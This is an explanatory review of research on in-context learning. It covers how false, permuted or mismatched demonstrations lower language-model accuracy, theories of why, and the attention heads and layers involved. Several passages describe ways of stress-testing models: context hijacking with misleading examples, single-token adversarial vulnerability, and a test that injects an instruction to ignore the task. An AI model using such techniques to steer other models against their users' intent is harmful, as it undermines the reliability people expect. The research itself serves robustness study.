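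In a longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve, the model compares the demonstration's question with the new one, lists the ideas that might carry over, and then writes a new trace without the demonstration's trace in its prompt. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME from 42.0% zero-shot to 48.0%. But the procedure also uses more computation, and taking the most common of three zero-shot answers from the same model gave 46.7%. Across three models, Insight-to-Solve beat this voting method by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME and by at most 0.2 points on GPQA, so much of its gain over zero-shot may come from the extra computation.

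### Examples that do not match the question

A correct demonstration can also lower performance if it is the wrong kind of example for the question. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* by editing the inputs of demonstrations and giving each edited input its correct answer. For example, in a film review from SST-2, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and the label from positive to negative. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, and they averaged the results over 100 random selections.

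The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews for some of the 15 models. In the last column, the demonstrations use neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" instead of reviews, to check whether any disruption of the examples would have the same effect.

| Accuracy on ordinary reviews (%) | Zero-shot | Original demonstrations | Edited demonstrations | Neutral statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
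| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 demonstrations edited, 12 of the 15 models scored below zero-shot, seven of them by more than 5 points. The other five lost less than a point, too little to count as clear harm. The neutral statements usually caused much smaller losses, so removing the original reviews does not fully explain the drop.

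Smaller models generally lost more accuracy than larger ones, the opposite of the usual pattern with permuted labels. This may be because larger models are better at working out the rule their examples follow, and the edited reviews still follow the true rule.

Qiu and colleagues then used edited reviews as the test questions. This time the original demonstrations were the harmful ones, and they lowered 11 of the 15 models below their zero-shot performance. Both sets of demonstrations were correctly labeled, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.3% with the original ones and 99.2% with the edited ones, compared with 79.1% zero-shot.

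The paper defines the usefulness of a demonstration by its effect on risk, the average loss over the questions the model will face:

$$\text{utility of demonstration } i = R_Q(D \text{ without } i) - R_Q(D)$$

Here $R_Q(D)$ is the risk on questions drawn from $Q$ when the prompt contains all the demonstrations in $D$. A demonstration has negative utility if removing it would lower the risk. Its utility depends on $Q$ and on the other demonstrations in the prompt, so we can't determine it by inspecting only that demonstration.

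Qiu and colleagues explain their results as a shift in evidence. A model uses its demonstrations to infer which inputs are likely as well as which rule to apply, and many examples with negations may lead it to treat reversal as part of the task. But matching the examples to the questions doesn't always help. On edited reviews, the smallest Qwen3.5 model fell from 58.2% zero-shot to 15.8% with edited demonstrations. The researchers call their account an abstraction, not a complete explanation of the mechanism.

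Choosing demonstrations that resemble the question is not enough to prevent this harm either. The edited reviews were worded much like the originals, and a less similar version did less damage when only a few demonstrations were edited. Wang and colleagues also chose their demonstrations for similarity.

### Tasks that gain from correct demonstrations

Demonstrations tend to help when they supply a procedure or an answer format that the model lacks. They helped most models on ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Qiu and colleagues gave each model eight demonstrations with worked reasoning, then added irrelevant facts to them and shuffled the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-70B scored 58.3% zero-shot, 75.0% with the original demonstrations and 69.7% with all eight edited. Across 12 models and three levels of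 difficulty, models with all eight demonstrations edited scored higher than zero-shot in 33 of 36 cases.

Models that already do well zero-shot have less to gain from demonstrations. On the same hard puzzles, Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% zero-shot and 85.9% with the original demonstrations. In mathematics, even after correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that worked solutions clearly helped weaker or older models such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B.

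*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in favour of demonstrations. For every prompt, it assigns a fruit to each point on a grid in a new layout and gives the model a list of the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. It also gives the model a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit lies two steps to the right of the first. The model then has to make the same move from another fruit. Earlier work had found that models do badly at this task.

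Matsutani and colleagues added as many as 32 complete demonstrations to the prompt, each with its own walk and a different arrangement of fruits. In the main test, accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 models on all five grid layouts, and levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew. It also rose when the demonstrations used a different layout from the question. They report gains for nine models from seven families in total, and further gains on ARC-AGI puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello.

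Even the prompt without added demonstrations contains the pairs of fruits, so the baseline in this study is not zero-shot in the usual sense. The result therefore shows that complete examples from other grids help a model that already has a few partial examples from its own grid.

The researchers also tested what the added demonstrations changed inside the model. They trained a probe, a small program that reads the model's hidden states, to tell which fruits were neighbours on the grid. The probe worked about equally well with and without the demonstrations, so the model had built a map of the grid even without them. But erasing that map from the hidden states hurt performance more when the prompt contained the demonstrations, which suggests that they helped the model use the map.

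Correct demonstrations can lower performance even when a model's zero-shot score is already low. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved fewer than half of the AIME problems without examples, and correct worked solutions to similar problems still lowered its score, possibly because a reasoning model already has its own way of working through such problems and a long solution to a different problem interferes with it. In the fruit task, by contrast, the demonstrations show a procedure that the model does not reliably carry out by itself.

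## Why a model trusts the examples in its prompt

Language models learn by predicting how text continues. If the first three reviews in a document have the wrong label, the fourth probably does too, so a model that predicts text well will tend to repeat the mistake. Several theories make this idea precise, and the best known describes in-context learning as statistical inference about which task the prompt demonstrates.

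### Inferring a hidden task

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, credits the first theory of this kind to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Bayesian inference means starting with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and updating it as evidence arrives. Xie and colleagues assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that determines which words tend to follow which. In biographies, for example, a nationality often follows a name. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the model infers that nationalities follow names here and answers "Polish".

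The model doesn't have to settle on one concept. It averages over all of them:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{answer} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible concept, and its weight $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is proportional to its prior times the probability that it would produce this prompt. (The paper uses an integral instead of a sum.) As demonstrations accumulate, the concept that produced them should gain nearly all the weight.

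Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if each demonstration carries enough information to outweigh the noise from the unnatural transitions between demonstrations. In a biography, an occupation might follow "German", but in the prompt another person's name does. The theorem also assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, that the concept behind the prompt appears in the training data, and that all the demonstrations and the question share that concept.

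This inference does not check whether the demonstrations are correct. The theorem guarantees the best possible answers under the process that produced the demonstrations. If a careless annotator reversed every label, that process includes the reversal, and a model that infers it correctly will give reversed answers. A Bayesian reasoner could in principle consider that the examples might be wrong and the user might still want the truth, but the assumption of one shared concept rules this out.

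The theory also explains why models sometimes tolerate random labels. A Stanford AI Lab blog post, which draws on this work and on experiments by Min and colleagues, notes that the inputs, the set of labels and the format all help to identify the task. Random labels remove only the link between inputs and answers. If the model already learned that link in training, it may be able to find it from the rest of the prompt.

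### A worked example

The following calculation is simplified and uses invented numbers. Suppose a model assigns prior probabilities to only two tasks for a set of film reviews: 0.99 to the true labelling and 0.01 to the permuted one. Under either task, it assigns each label a 10% chance of being a mistake.

The odds of the permuted task start at 1 to 99. A false demonstration has a probability of 0.9 under the permuted task and 0.1 under the true one, so each one multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

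| False demonstrations | Odds of the permuted task | Probability of the permuted task | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 83% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 54% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% | 20% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 99% | 11% |

The model's preferred answer changes at the third false demonstration. If the prior for the permuted task were a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, the change would come only two demonstrations later, at the fifth, because the evidence from each demonstration multiplies. With the original prior and an assumed 30% label noise, the change would come at the sixth.

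True demonstrations cancel false ones, because each divides the odds by 9. With $f$ false and $t$ true demonstrations:

$$\text{odds of the permuted task} = \frac{9^{\,f-t}}{99}$$

Only the difference between the number of false and true demonstrations matters. Three false demonstrations and one true one leave the permuted task at 45%, the same as two false ones alone. The answer changes only if the false demonstrations outnumber the true ones by at least three.

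Random labels cancel out on average in this model, but about 23% of prompts with 16 random labels will contain at least ten false ones, and the model would then reverse its answers.

Real models probably add up evidence more slowly than this. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence from $N$ examples as growing in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that each new example adds less. The probability of a task then follows an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and a rapid switch later. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same form and gives the point at which the model tips towards a hypothesis:

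$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds and $\gamma$ measures the strength of the evidence. In the film-review example, $b = \ln(1/99) \approx -4.6$ and $\gamma = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With $\alpha = 0$ the tipping point is 2.1 demonstrations, which matches the table. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would be 4.4.

### Task retrieval and task learning

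Xie and colleagues' theorem covers only tasks that appear in the training data. They also trained small transformers on GINC, an artificial dataset with five concepts, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts outside those five. Large models can do more. In an experiment cited in the Stanford AI Lab post, GPT-3 learned an arbitrary classification almost perfectly, labelling sports as animals and vegetables as sports.

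Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, built a model that allows for both cases. They replace text with pairs of numbers. Each task has a linear function $w$, which turns an input $x$ into a label $y$, and a typical input. The training tasks fall into groups, and the tasks within a group vary randomly around its centre. Lin and Lee assume a predictor that has learned this distribution perfectly, and demonstrations whose labels follow one linear function without noise. The best prediction is then:

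$$\hat{y} = x \cdot \sum_{m} \tilde{\pi}_m \tilde{w}_m$$

The demonstrations affect the sum in two ways. They change $\tilde{\pi}_m$, the probability that the task belongs to group $m$. When this effect dominates, the predictor chooses among tasks it learned in training, which Lin and Lee call task retrieval. The demonstrations also move $\tilde{w}_m$, the centre of each group, towards the function they follow. When this second effect dominates, the predictor is in the task-learning mode, and its training matters little.

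The second effect is easiest to see in one dimension. If the squares of the inputs average 1, the new centre is:

$$\tilde{w}_m = \frac{w_m + k\delta\, w^*}{1 + k\delta}$$

Here $k$ is the number of demonstrations, $w^*$ is the function they follow, and $\delta$ is the variance of tasks within a group divided by the variance of the label noise in training. With $\delta = 1/16$, a value from one of Lin and Lee's simulations, the centre has moved halfway after 16 demonstrations. The group probabilities can change much faster, so retrieval tends to come first when $\delta$ is small.

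Lin and Lee trained a 10-layer transformer on such data, and its predictions came close to the ideal predictor's, though less so with more groups or more dimensions. This shows that the architecture can approximate the calculation when trained on exactly this problem. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which learn from text.

### Early ascent

Lin and Lee use the term "early ascent" for error that first rises and then falls as the number of demonstrations grows. Their real-world example is GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages, where accuracy was 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% with one demonstration and 86.4% with many.

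In their account, the first few demonstrations retrieve the wrong task because the demonstrations' inputs resemble that task's inputs. In the simplest simulation, training paired inputs near +1 with a downward-sloping line and inputs near −1 with an upward-sloping one. The demonstrations pair inputs near +1 with the upward slope, so the inputs suggest the downward-sloping line, which is wrong here. Because the training labels were noisy, the inputs favour the wrong line about twice as strongly as the labels count against it. Up to about 32 demonstrations, retrieval dominates and pulls the prediction towards the wrong line. With more demonstrations, task learning dominates and the error falls.

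Lin and Lee also prove a general version. If following the most misleading task would cause more error than answering zero-shot, and the tasks within each group vary little enough, then for some number of demonstrations the expected error is higher than with none.

All the demonstrations in this analysis are correct, so it offers one explanation for why correct demonstrations can reduce performance, as Qiu and colleagues showed with edited film reviews. Lin and Lee give an example in which the prompt to GPT-3.5 contained an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about bananas. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

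Xie and colleagues also found settings in GINC where a few demonstrations were worse than none, but they suggest a competing explanation, that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt was distracting. The LAMBADA figures are consistent with both explanations. Neither can be used to predict how many demonstrations a particular task needs before performance recovers. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse with three demonstrations than with one, and their performance might or might not recover with more.

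### Why tolerance of biased labels ends

The two modes also imply that a few demonstrations can help even if their labels follow a slightly wrong rule, because they are enough for the model to retrieve the right task. With more of them, the model learns the wrong rule. Lin and Lee call this "bounded efficacy".

GPT-4 was given sums in which "(?)" replaced the plus sign. The demonstrations always gave an answer that was one too high, such as "73(?)80=154". The table converts the reported error rates into the share of answers that matched each rule.

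| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition (%) | Addition plus one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 |

With two demonstrations, GPT-4 mostly gave the ordinary sum, without the extra 1 in the demonstrations. With eight, it mostly included the 1, and it gave the ordinary sum less often than it did zero-shot. But that baseline means little, because the zero-shot prompt didn't explain what "(?)" stood for. Three of the four zero-shot replies printed in the paper were requests for more information. It is also debatable whether "addition plus one" was the wrong answer, since the prompt didn't specify ordinary addition.

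Lin and Lee's main result for biased labels is an upper limit on the risk, which here is the expected squared error measured against the intended function $w_\alpha$. The demonstrations follow a different function $w^*$ but are closer to the intended task's group than to any other. When tasks vary little within groups, there is a range of $k$ for which:

$$\text{risk} < \lVert w_\alpha - w^* \rVert^2 (1 + d\tau^2)\, \min\{1,\; 4k^2\delta^2(1+\tau^2)^2\} + \text{terms that shrink as } k \text{ grows}$$

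The inputs have $d$ dimensions and variance $\tau^2$ in each. The shrinking terms represent the chance of retrieving the wrong group, and they dominate at first. The first term represents learning the biased rule, and it grows with the square of $k$ until it reaches a ceiling set by the distance between the two functions. A rising upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself rises, but another theorem in the paper shows that, with enough demonstrations, the predictor converges to $w^*$ and so learns the biased rule.

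Lin and Lee predict the same pattern for random labels. To test this, they extended Min and colleagues' experiment beyond 32 demonstrations, using five of the same classification datasets with Mistral, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4 models. Error eventually rose with random labels, and it rose after far fewer demonstrations than with correct labels, so prompt length was not the main cause. This may explain part of the 2022 dispute, but not all of it, because *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found clear harm from wrong labels with only 16 demonstrations.

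### Where counting evidence fails

The Bayesian account explains why more false demonstrations do more damage, but it does not easily explain why a single one can do so much. Suppose a model has no prior preference between two rules and sees seven demonstrations of the first and one of the second. With 10% label noise, the odds in favour of the first rule are $9^6$, or about 530,000 to 1. Even with 30% noise, they are about 160 to 1. Yet Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, measured an average loss of 16 points from one corrupted demonstration, and losses persisted when correct demonstrations outnumbered it seven to one.

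Order is another problem, because a simple count doesn't depend on it. Zhao and colleagues lowered GPT-3's accuracy by 37 points by swapping two demonstrations. Xie and colleagues' full theory allows for some effect of order, since the joins between demonstrations also affect the inference. In GINC, reordering the same four demonstrations changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

The theory also doesn't explain the effect of model size, because it assumes a perfect predictor. In one version of GINC, transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted the training distribution equally well, but the 16-layer model scored 84.7% on in-context learning and the 12-layer model scored 81.2%. Something other than the quality of text prediction must explain the difference, and perhaps also why larger models follow permuted labels more closely.

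### The gradient-descent view

A different proposal starts from how attention works. Gradient descent is the usual method for training a neural network, and it adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one such step on the demonstrations, without changing the model's actual weights. For a linear function that starts at zero, the prediction after one step is:

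$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Each demonstration contributes its label $y_i$, weighted by how closely its input $x_i$ matches the question $x$. Attention also computes a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so a layer can carry out this calculation directly. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single simplified layer on random linear functions, its predictions were almost identical to those of gradient descent.

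A false label enters this sum in the same way as a true one, and it counts for more if its input resembles the question. The sum also doesn't limit the effect of extreme values. Suppose eight demonstrations all have an input and a label of 1, the question is also 1, and $\eta = 1$. The prediction is then 1. Changing one label to −1 lowers it to 0.75, but changing it to −100 lowers it to about −11.6. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that simplified transformers of this kind are vulnerable to changes in a single token, and traces the weakness to the learning method. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, has the same weakness.

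This view therefore explains how one bad example can outweigh several good ones, at least when labels can be any number. It explains less about classification, where a false label can only be another word from a short list. In the example above, the answer kept the same sign after the change to −1.

Its predictions about scale are also hard to reconcile with the experiments. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) analyses examples that pull a model away from its original answer. As in the Bayesian account, the model is easier to sway when there are more of these examples. The analysis also predicts that well-trained models with more layers should resist better, but the larger language models that Wei and colleagues tested followed permuted labels more closely. This isn't a direct contradiction, because depth and size are different.

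The simplified layer leaves out softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises this omission and the reliance on linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a real language model, and found that the two changed its outputs differently. Shen and colleagues regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

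Gradient descent on its own also can't easily explain why random labels sometimes help, since they contain no rule to learn. The Bayesian account explains this well, because the inputs and format still identify a familiar task. The two views are compatible in principle, since gradient descent might be how a model calculates the conclusion it should draw from its prompt under the Bayesian account.

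Models may also simply copy answers from earlier in the prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* examines whether a model acts as a Bayesian reasoner or as a pattern-matcher that copies recent tokens. It can be hard to tell which from the model's answers. After Liu's eight demonstrations labelled "cat", a model would answer "cat" whether it was copying or had inferred a task in which the answer is always "cat".

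## Where in the network false demonstrations take over

To tell copying from inference, researchers look at the layers and attention heads that produce a model's answer. Halawi et al. (ICLR 2024) suspected that a model given false demonstrations often favours the right answer partway through its layers, then switches to a wrong answer in later ones.

### The permuted-label experiment

The study covered 14 classification datasets and 11 models, three of them instruction-tuned. The models ranged from Pythia with 410 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. For each model and dataset, the researchers built 1,000 prompts with a given number of demonstrations, up to 40 for most models. The demonstration labels were either all correct or permuted.

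The accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations generally grew as the prompts got longer. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's gap was 28 points for permuted labels, 15 for random labels and 12 when half the labels were correct. Accuracy fell smoothly as the share of false demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%.

Halawi and colleagues also checked whether GPT-J was following the permuted labels or getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none. Its errors were therefore not purely random, though some may still have come from confusion. In Krishna Kumar's later test with eight demonstrations, most of Llama's errors on news topics did not match the permuted label.

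### The logit lens

To find where the error arises, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the model's final step, the unembedding, to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the last token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is a standard rescaling, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's ordinary output. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so reading GPT-J's answer after layer 16 is the same as zeroing out what its last 12 layers would add.

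Suppose the first 16 layers give "Positive" a lead of 1.2 over "Negative" for a favourable review, and the later layers add 2.0 to the score for "Negative". Ignoring the rescaling, the answer after layer 16 is right, but "Negative" finishes 0.8 ahead, so the final answer is wrong.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, warns that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, not what the model uses. Later layers can also rely on information that never shows up as a likely word, so a low score at a middle layer is weak evidence that the answer is missing. A high score is more informative, because the logit lens finds the answer only in the form from which the model reads its own output. Halawi and colleagues contrast this with a trained probe, which may find the answer in a form the model never uses.

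### Critical layers and overthinking

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels, but it diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers. They locate these by finding where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. This happened between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, and at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, so the split can come halfway through the network or earlier.

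After the critical layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. This drop is an example of overthinking, where a middle layer gives a better answer than the final layer. The table shows the effect of zeroing the late layers, or only their attention heads. The figures are averages over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Calibrated accuracy (%) | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
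|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels, full model | 42.0 | 37.4 | 45.2 |
| Permuted labels, late layers zeroed | 44.6 | 47.7 | 46.1 |
| Permuted labels, late heads zeroed | 46.1 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Correct labels, full model | 54.2 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Correct labels, late layers zeroed | 53.7 | 64.0 | 62.2 |

GPT-J gained 10 points with permuted labels and lost only 1.5 with correct ones. GPT-NeoX gained less than a point, which is within the margin of error, and GPT2-XL fell in between. The averages therefore clearly support overthinking in only one of these three models, although it appeared to some extent in all 11. Stopping at a chosen layer beat the full model on 11 to 16 of the 16 datasets, two of which are toy tasks.

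Anyone who wants to use early exit as a safeguard first needs a way to choose that layer. The researchers stopped GPT-NeoX after layer 32 for the averages above but after layer 27 for the comparison by dataset, and the best layer for one model is little guide to the best layer for another.

Even for GPT-J, zeroing the late layers only narrowed the gap from 28 to 16 points. By layer 16, the false labels had already reduced accuracy somewhat. It is also unclear how close 47.7% is to GPT-J's zero-shot baseline, because Halawi and colleagues plot zero-shot accuracy as a curve without giving figures.

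The effect also depends on the wording of the prompt. On film reviews from SST-2, GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell across the layers with 10 of 15 prompt formats. Four formats did not show this pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels.

One possible explanation is that the model treats the permuted labels as new names for the classes and ignores their usual meaning. To test this, the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Accuracy still declined in the late layers, but no middle layer did better than chance. So the correct answers in the original experiment depended on the ordinary meaning of the labels, which the model had learned in training.

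Halawi and colleagues report that models sometimes also overthink with correct demonstrations, and that stopping at the critical layer helped on most datasets. They mention a net benefit for GPT2-XL, but in their averages, stopping there lowers its score by up to half a point when the labels are correct.

### False induction heads

Zeroing GPT-J's late attention heads helped almost exactly as much as zeroing its late layers entirely. Zeroing the rest of those layers, which processes each token separately, raised accuracy with permuted labels by only half a point. This makes sense because only attention can bring information from the demonstrations to the question.

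The researchers then looked for heads that copy false labels, starting from induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and "Marie" appears again, the head attends to "Curie" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed "Marie" earlier.

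A false induction head would do the same with classes of input instead of exact words. In a toy dataset called Unnatural, the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose the demonstrations label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the question is "beet". Such a head would:

- attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations;
- attend mainly to labels that follow inputs of the same class, here the vegetables;
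- raise the probability of the label it finds there, "sport".

Halawi and colleagues measure the first two properties with a prefix-matching score:

$$PM = \sum_{\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{c-1} \sum_{\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention that the head gives to the label of demonstration $i$ when the model reads the question, and $c$ is the number of possible labels. If a head gives 60% of its attention to labels after vegetables and 20% to the other labels combined, its score is $0.6 - 0.2/2 = 0.5$. A head that gives 30% to the labels of each of the three classes scores $0.3 - 0.6/2 = 0$, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

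The scores stayed low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the heads appear late because they depend on complex features of the examples, which the early layers haven't yet computed.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers zeroed the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores, about 1% of its heads. This reduced the gap between correct and permuted prompts by 38.9% on average over the 14 datasets and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about 1.3 points. The gap shrank by 32% on one news-topic dataset but by 15% on SICK, the sentence-pair task. Zeroing five random heads barely helped with false demonstrations and sometimes widened the gap.

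The five heads were selected using only the toy dataset, which makes their effect on the other 14 datasets more convincing. They also reduced the gap by 31% for random labels and 15% for half-correct labels.

These averages can mislead, because even a small change in a small gap can be a large percentage. With half-correct labels, for example, zeroing random heads widened the gap by 16.5% on average, but most of that figure comes from a single dataset where the gap grew by more than 200%. The result for permuted labels is more reliable because those gaps were larger to begin with.

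To check the third property, Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the permuted label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's, on average. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Because the method rescales each head's output, the 6.5 can be used to compare heads but not to measure how far they move the model's final scores.

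Zeroing the five heads left most of the gap in place, and Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed other components. Zeroing a head can also harm performance by giving later layers hidden states unlike those in training, so the researchers suggest replacing the head's output with its average value in future work. They also concede that they studied a narrow setting, text classification with many false demonstrations. In a preliminary test, they instead injected an instruction to ignore the task and output "NONE", and GPT-NeoX did better at layer 20 than at its last layer.

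*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied sums whose answers are always one too high and found two more groups of heads that help to process false demonstrations: previous-token heads, like those that support ordinary induction, and "consolidation heads". Removing such heads could hurt the model when a user really wants the answer plus one, because they help it pick up that unusual rule.

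### Prompts with only one label

Liu applied the same tools to the earlier prompts in which the answer in all eight demonstrations is "cat". In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, answers decoded with the logit lens were nearly 100% accurate on descriptions of dogs at layers 9 to 11, but 0% accurate by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it, much as in overthinking.

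But every input scored described a dog, so a middle layer that favoured "dog" for every input would also get 100%. Accuracy also fell from nearly 100% to 49% in the late layers when the labels were balanced, which is hard to explain if the middle layers really distinguished dogs from cats. Scoring descriptions of cats as well, or calibrating the answers as Halawi and colleagues did, would help show whether they did.

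Liu's better evidence comes from activation patching, which runs a model on one prompt while inserting values from its run on another. In Pythia-1B, Liu inserted attention outputs from a balanced prompt at three of the 16 layers. This raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, close to the 44.3% the balanced prompt gave. Inserting the outputs of four of the 128 attention heads recovered 88% of the difference between the two prompts.

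However, zeroing heads did not work here. When Liu zeroed the heads that most directly promoted "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu suggests that other heads compensate for the zeroed ones. Halawi and colleagues had improved GPT-J by zeroing five of its heads, but the same repair may not work on another model or another kind of bad prompt.

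Liu also argues that false induction heads cannot explain the results with five different nonsense labels, because there was no single label to copy. This shows that copying one label cannot fully explain the results, but it doesn't rule out copying several. Halawi and colleagues show examples of heads that attend to earlier labels regardless of class, and a head like that could promote all five labels at once.

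### One false demonstration among several

In these experiments, false or one-sided labels usually filled much of the prompt. Jiao and colleagues instead corrupted only one demonstration. They tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to infer which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the second, invented words stand for colours and objects.

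The loss averaged 16 points, as mentioned earlier, but reached as much as 58 points on the arithmetic task. Its size depended on where in the prompt the false demonstration stood. When the demonstration changed a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the new answer used the demonstration's false operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A random choice between the two possible wrong operators would give 50%.

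These losses are relative to clean demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models can't do without examples. Zero-shot accuracy was 32 to 42% on the arithmetic task and 3 to 8% on the invented words, and clean demonstrations raised it to 69 to 100%. A typical prompt with one false demonstration therefore still gave much higher accuracy than no demonstrations. The worst loss, 58 points, leaves accuracy of at most 42%, which is around the zero-shot level.

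Jiao and colleagues describe two phases of processing. They trained probes to detect each operator in the early and middle layers and found signs of both the correct operator and the false one. They call this phase conflict creation. It is unclear how much this shows, because the probes learned to report whether any demonstration used a given operator. One demonstration that used multiplication would trigger the multiplication probe even if the model never represented multiplication as a possible answer.

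The second phase, conflict resolution, happens in the late layers. Under the logit lens, neither operator had a noticeable probability before then. In the last layer shown, the correct operator had a probability of 53% and the false one 0% when all four demonstrations were correct. Corrupting one demonstration changed these to 39% and 22%, so one false demonstration in four gave the false operator more than a third of their combined probability.

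The researchers then looked for heads responsible for each phase. Vulnerability heads concentrate on particular positions in the prompt and change their output strongly when the demonstration there is false. The score for a head at position $p$ multiplies the two:

$$V_p = A_p \times \frac{\lVert o_{\text{false}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

Here $A_p$ is the head's average attention to the tokens of demonstration $p$, and $o$ is the head's output when that demonstration is either false or clean. The original formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Most high-scoring heads were in the early and middle layers.

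Jiao and colleagues measured how much each attention head raises the score of the correct operator over the false one, and how far this preference drops when one demonstration is corrupted. The heads with the largest drop, called susceptible heads, are mainly in the late layers.

They tested both groups by masking 5, 8 or 10 heads at a time on the arithmetic task with one false demonstration. The table gives the best result for each model and the range for random heads. The gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise an accuracy of 60% to 66%.

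| Relative change in accuracy (%) | Vulnerability heads, best | Susceptible heads, best | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5 | +10.3 | −0.9 to −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9 | +1.9 | −0.4 to −4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1 | +4.3 | −0.7 to −4.4 |
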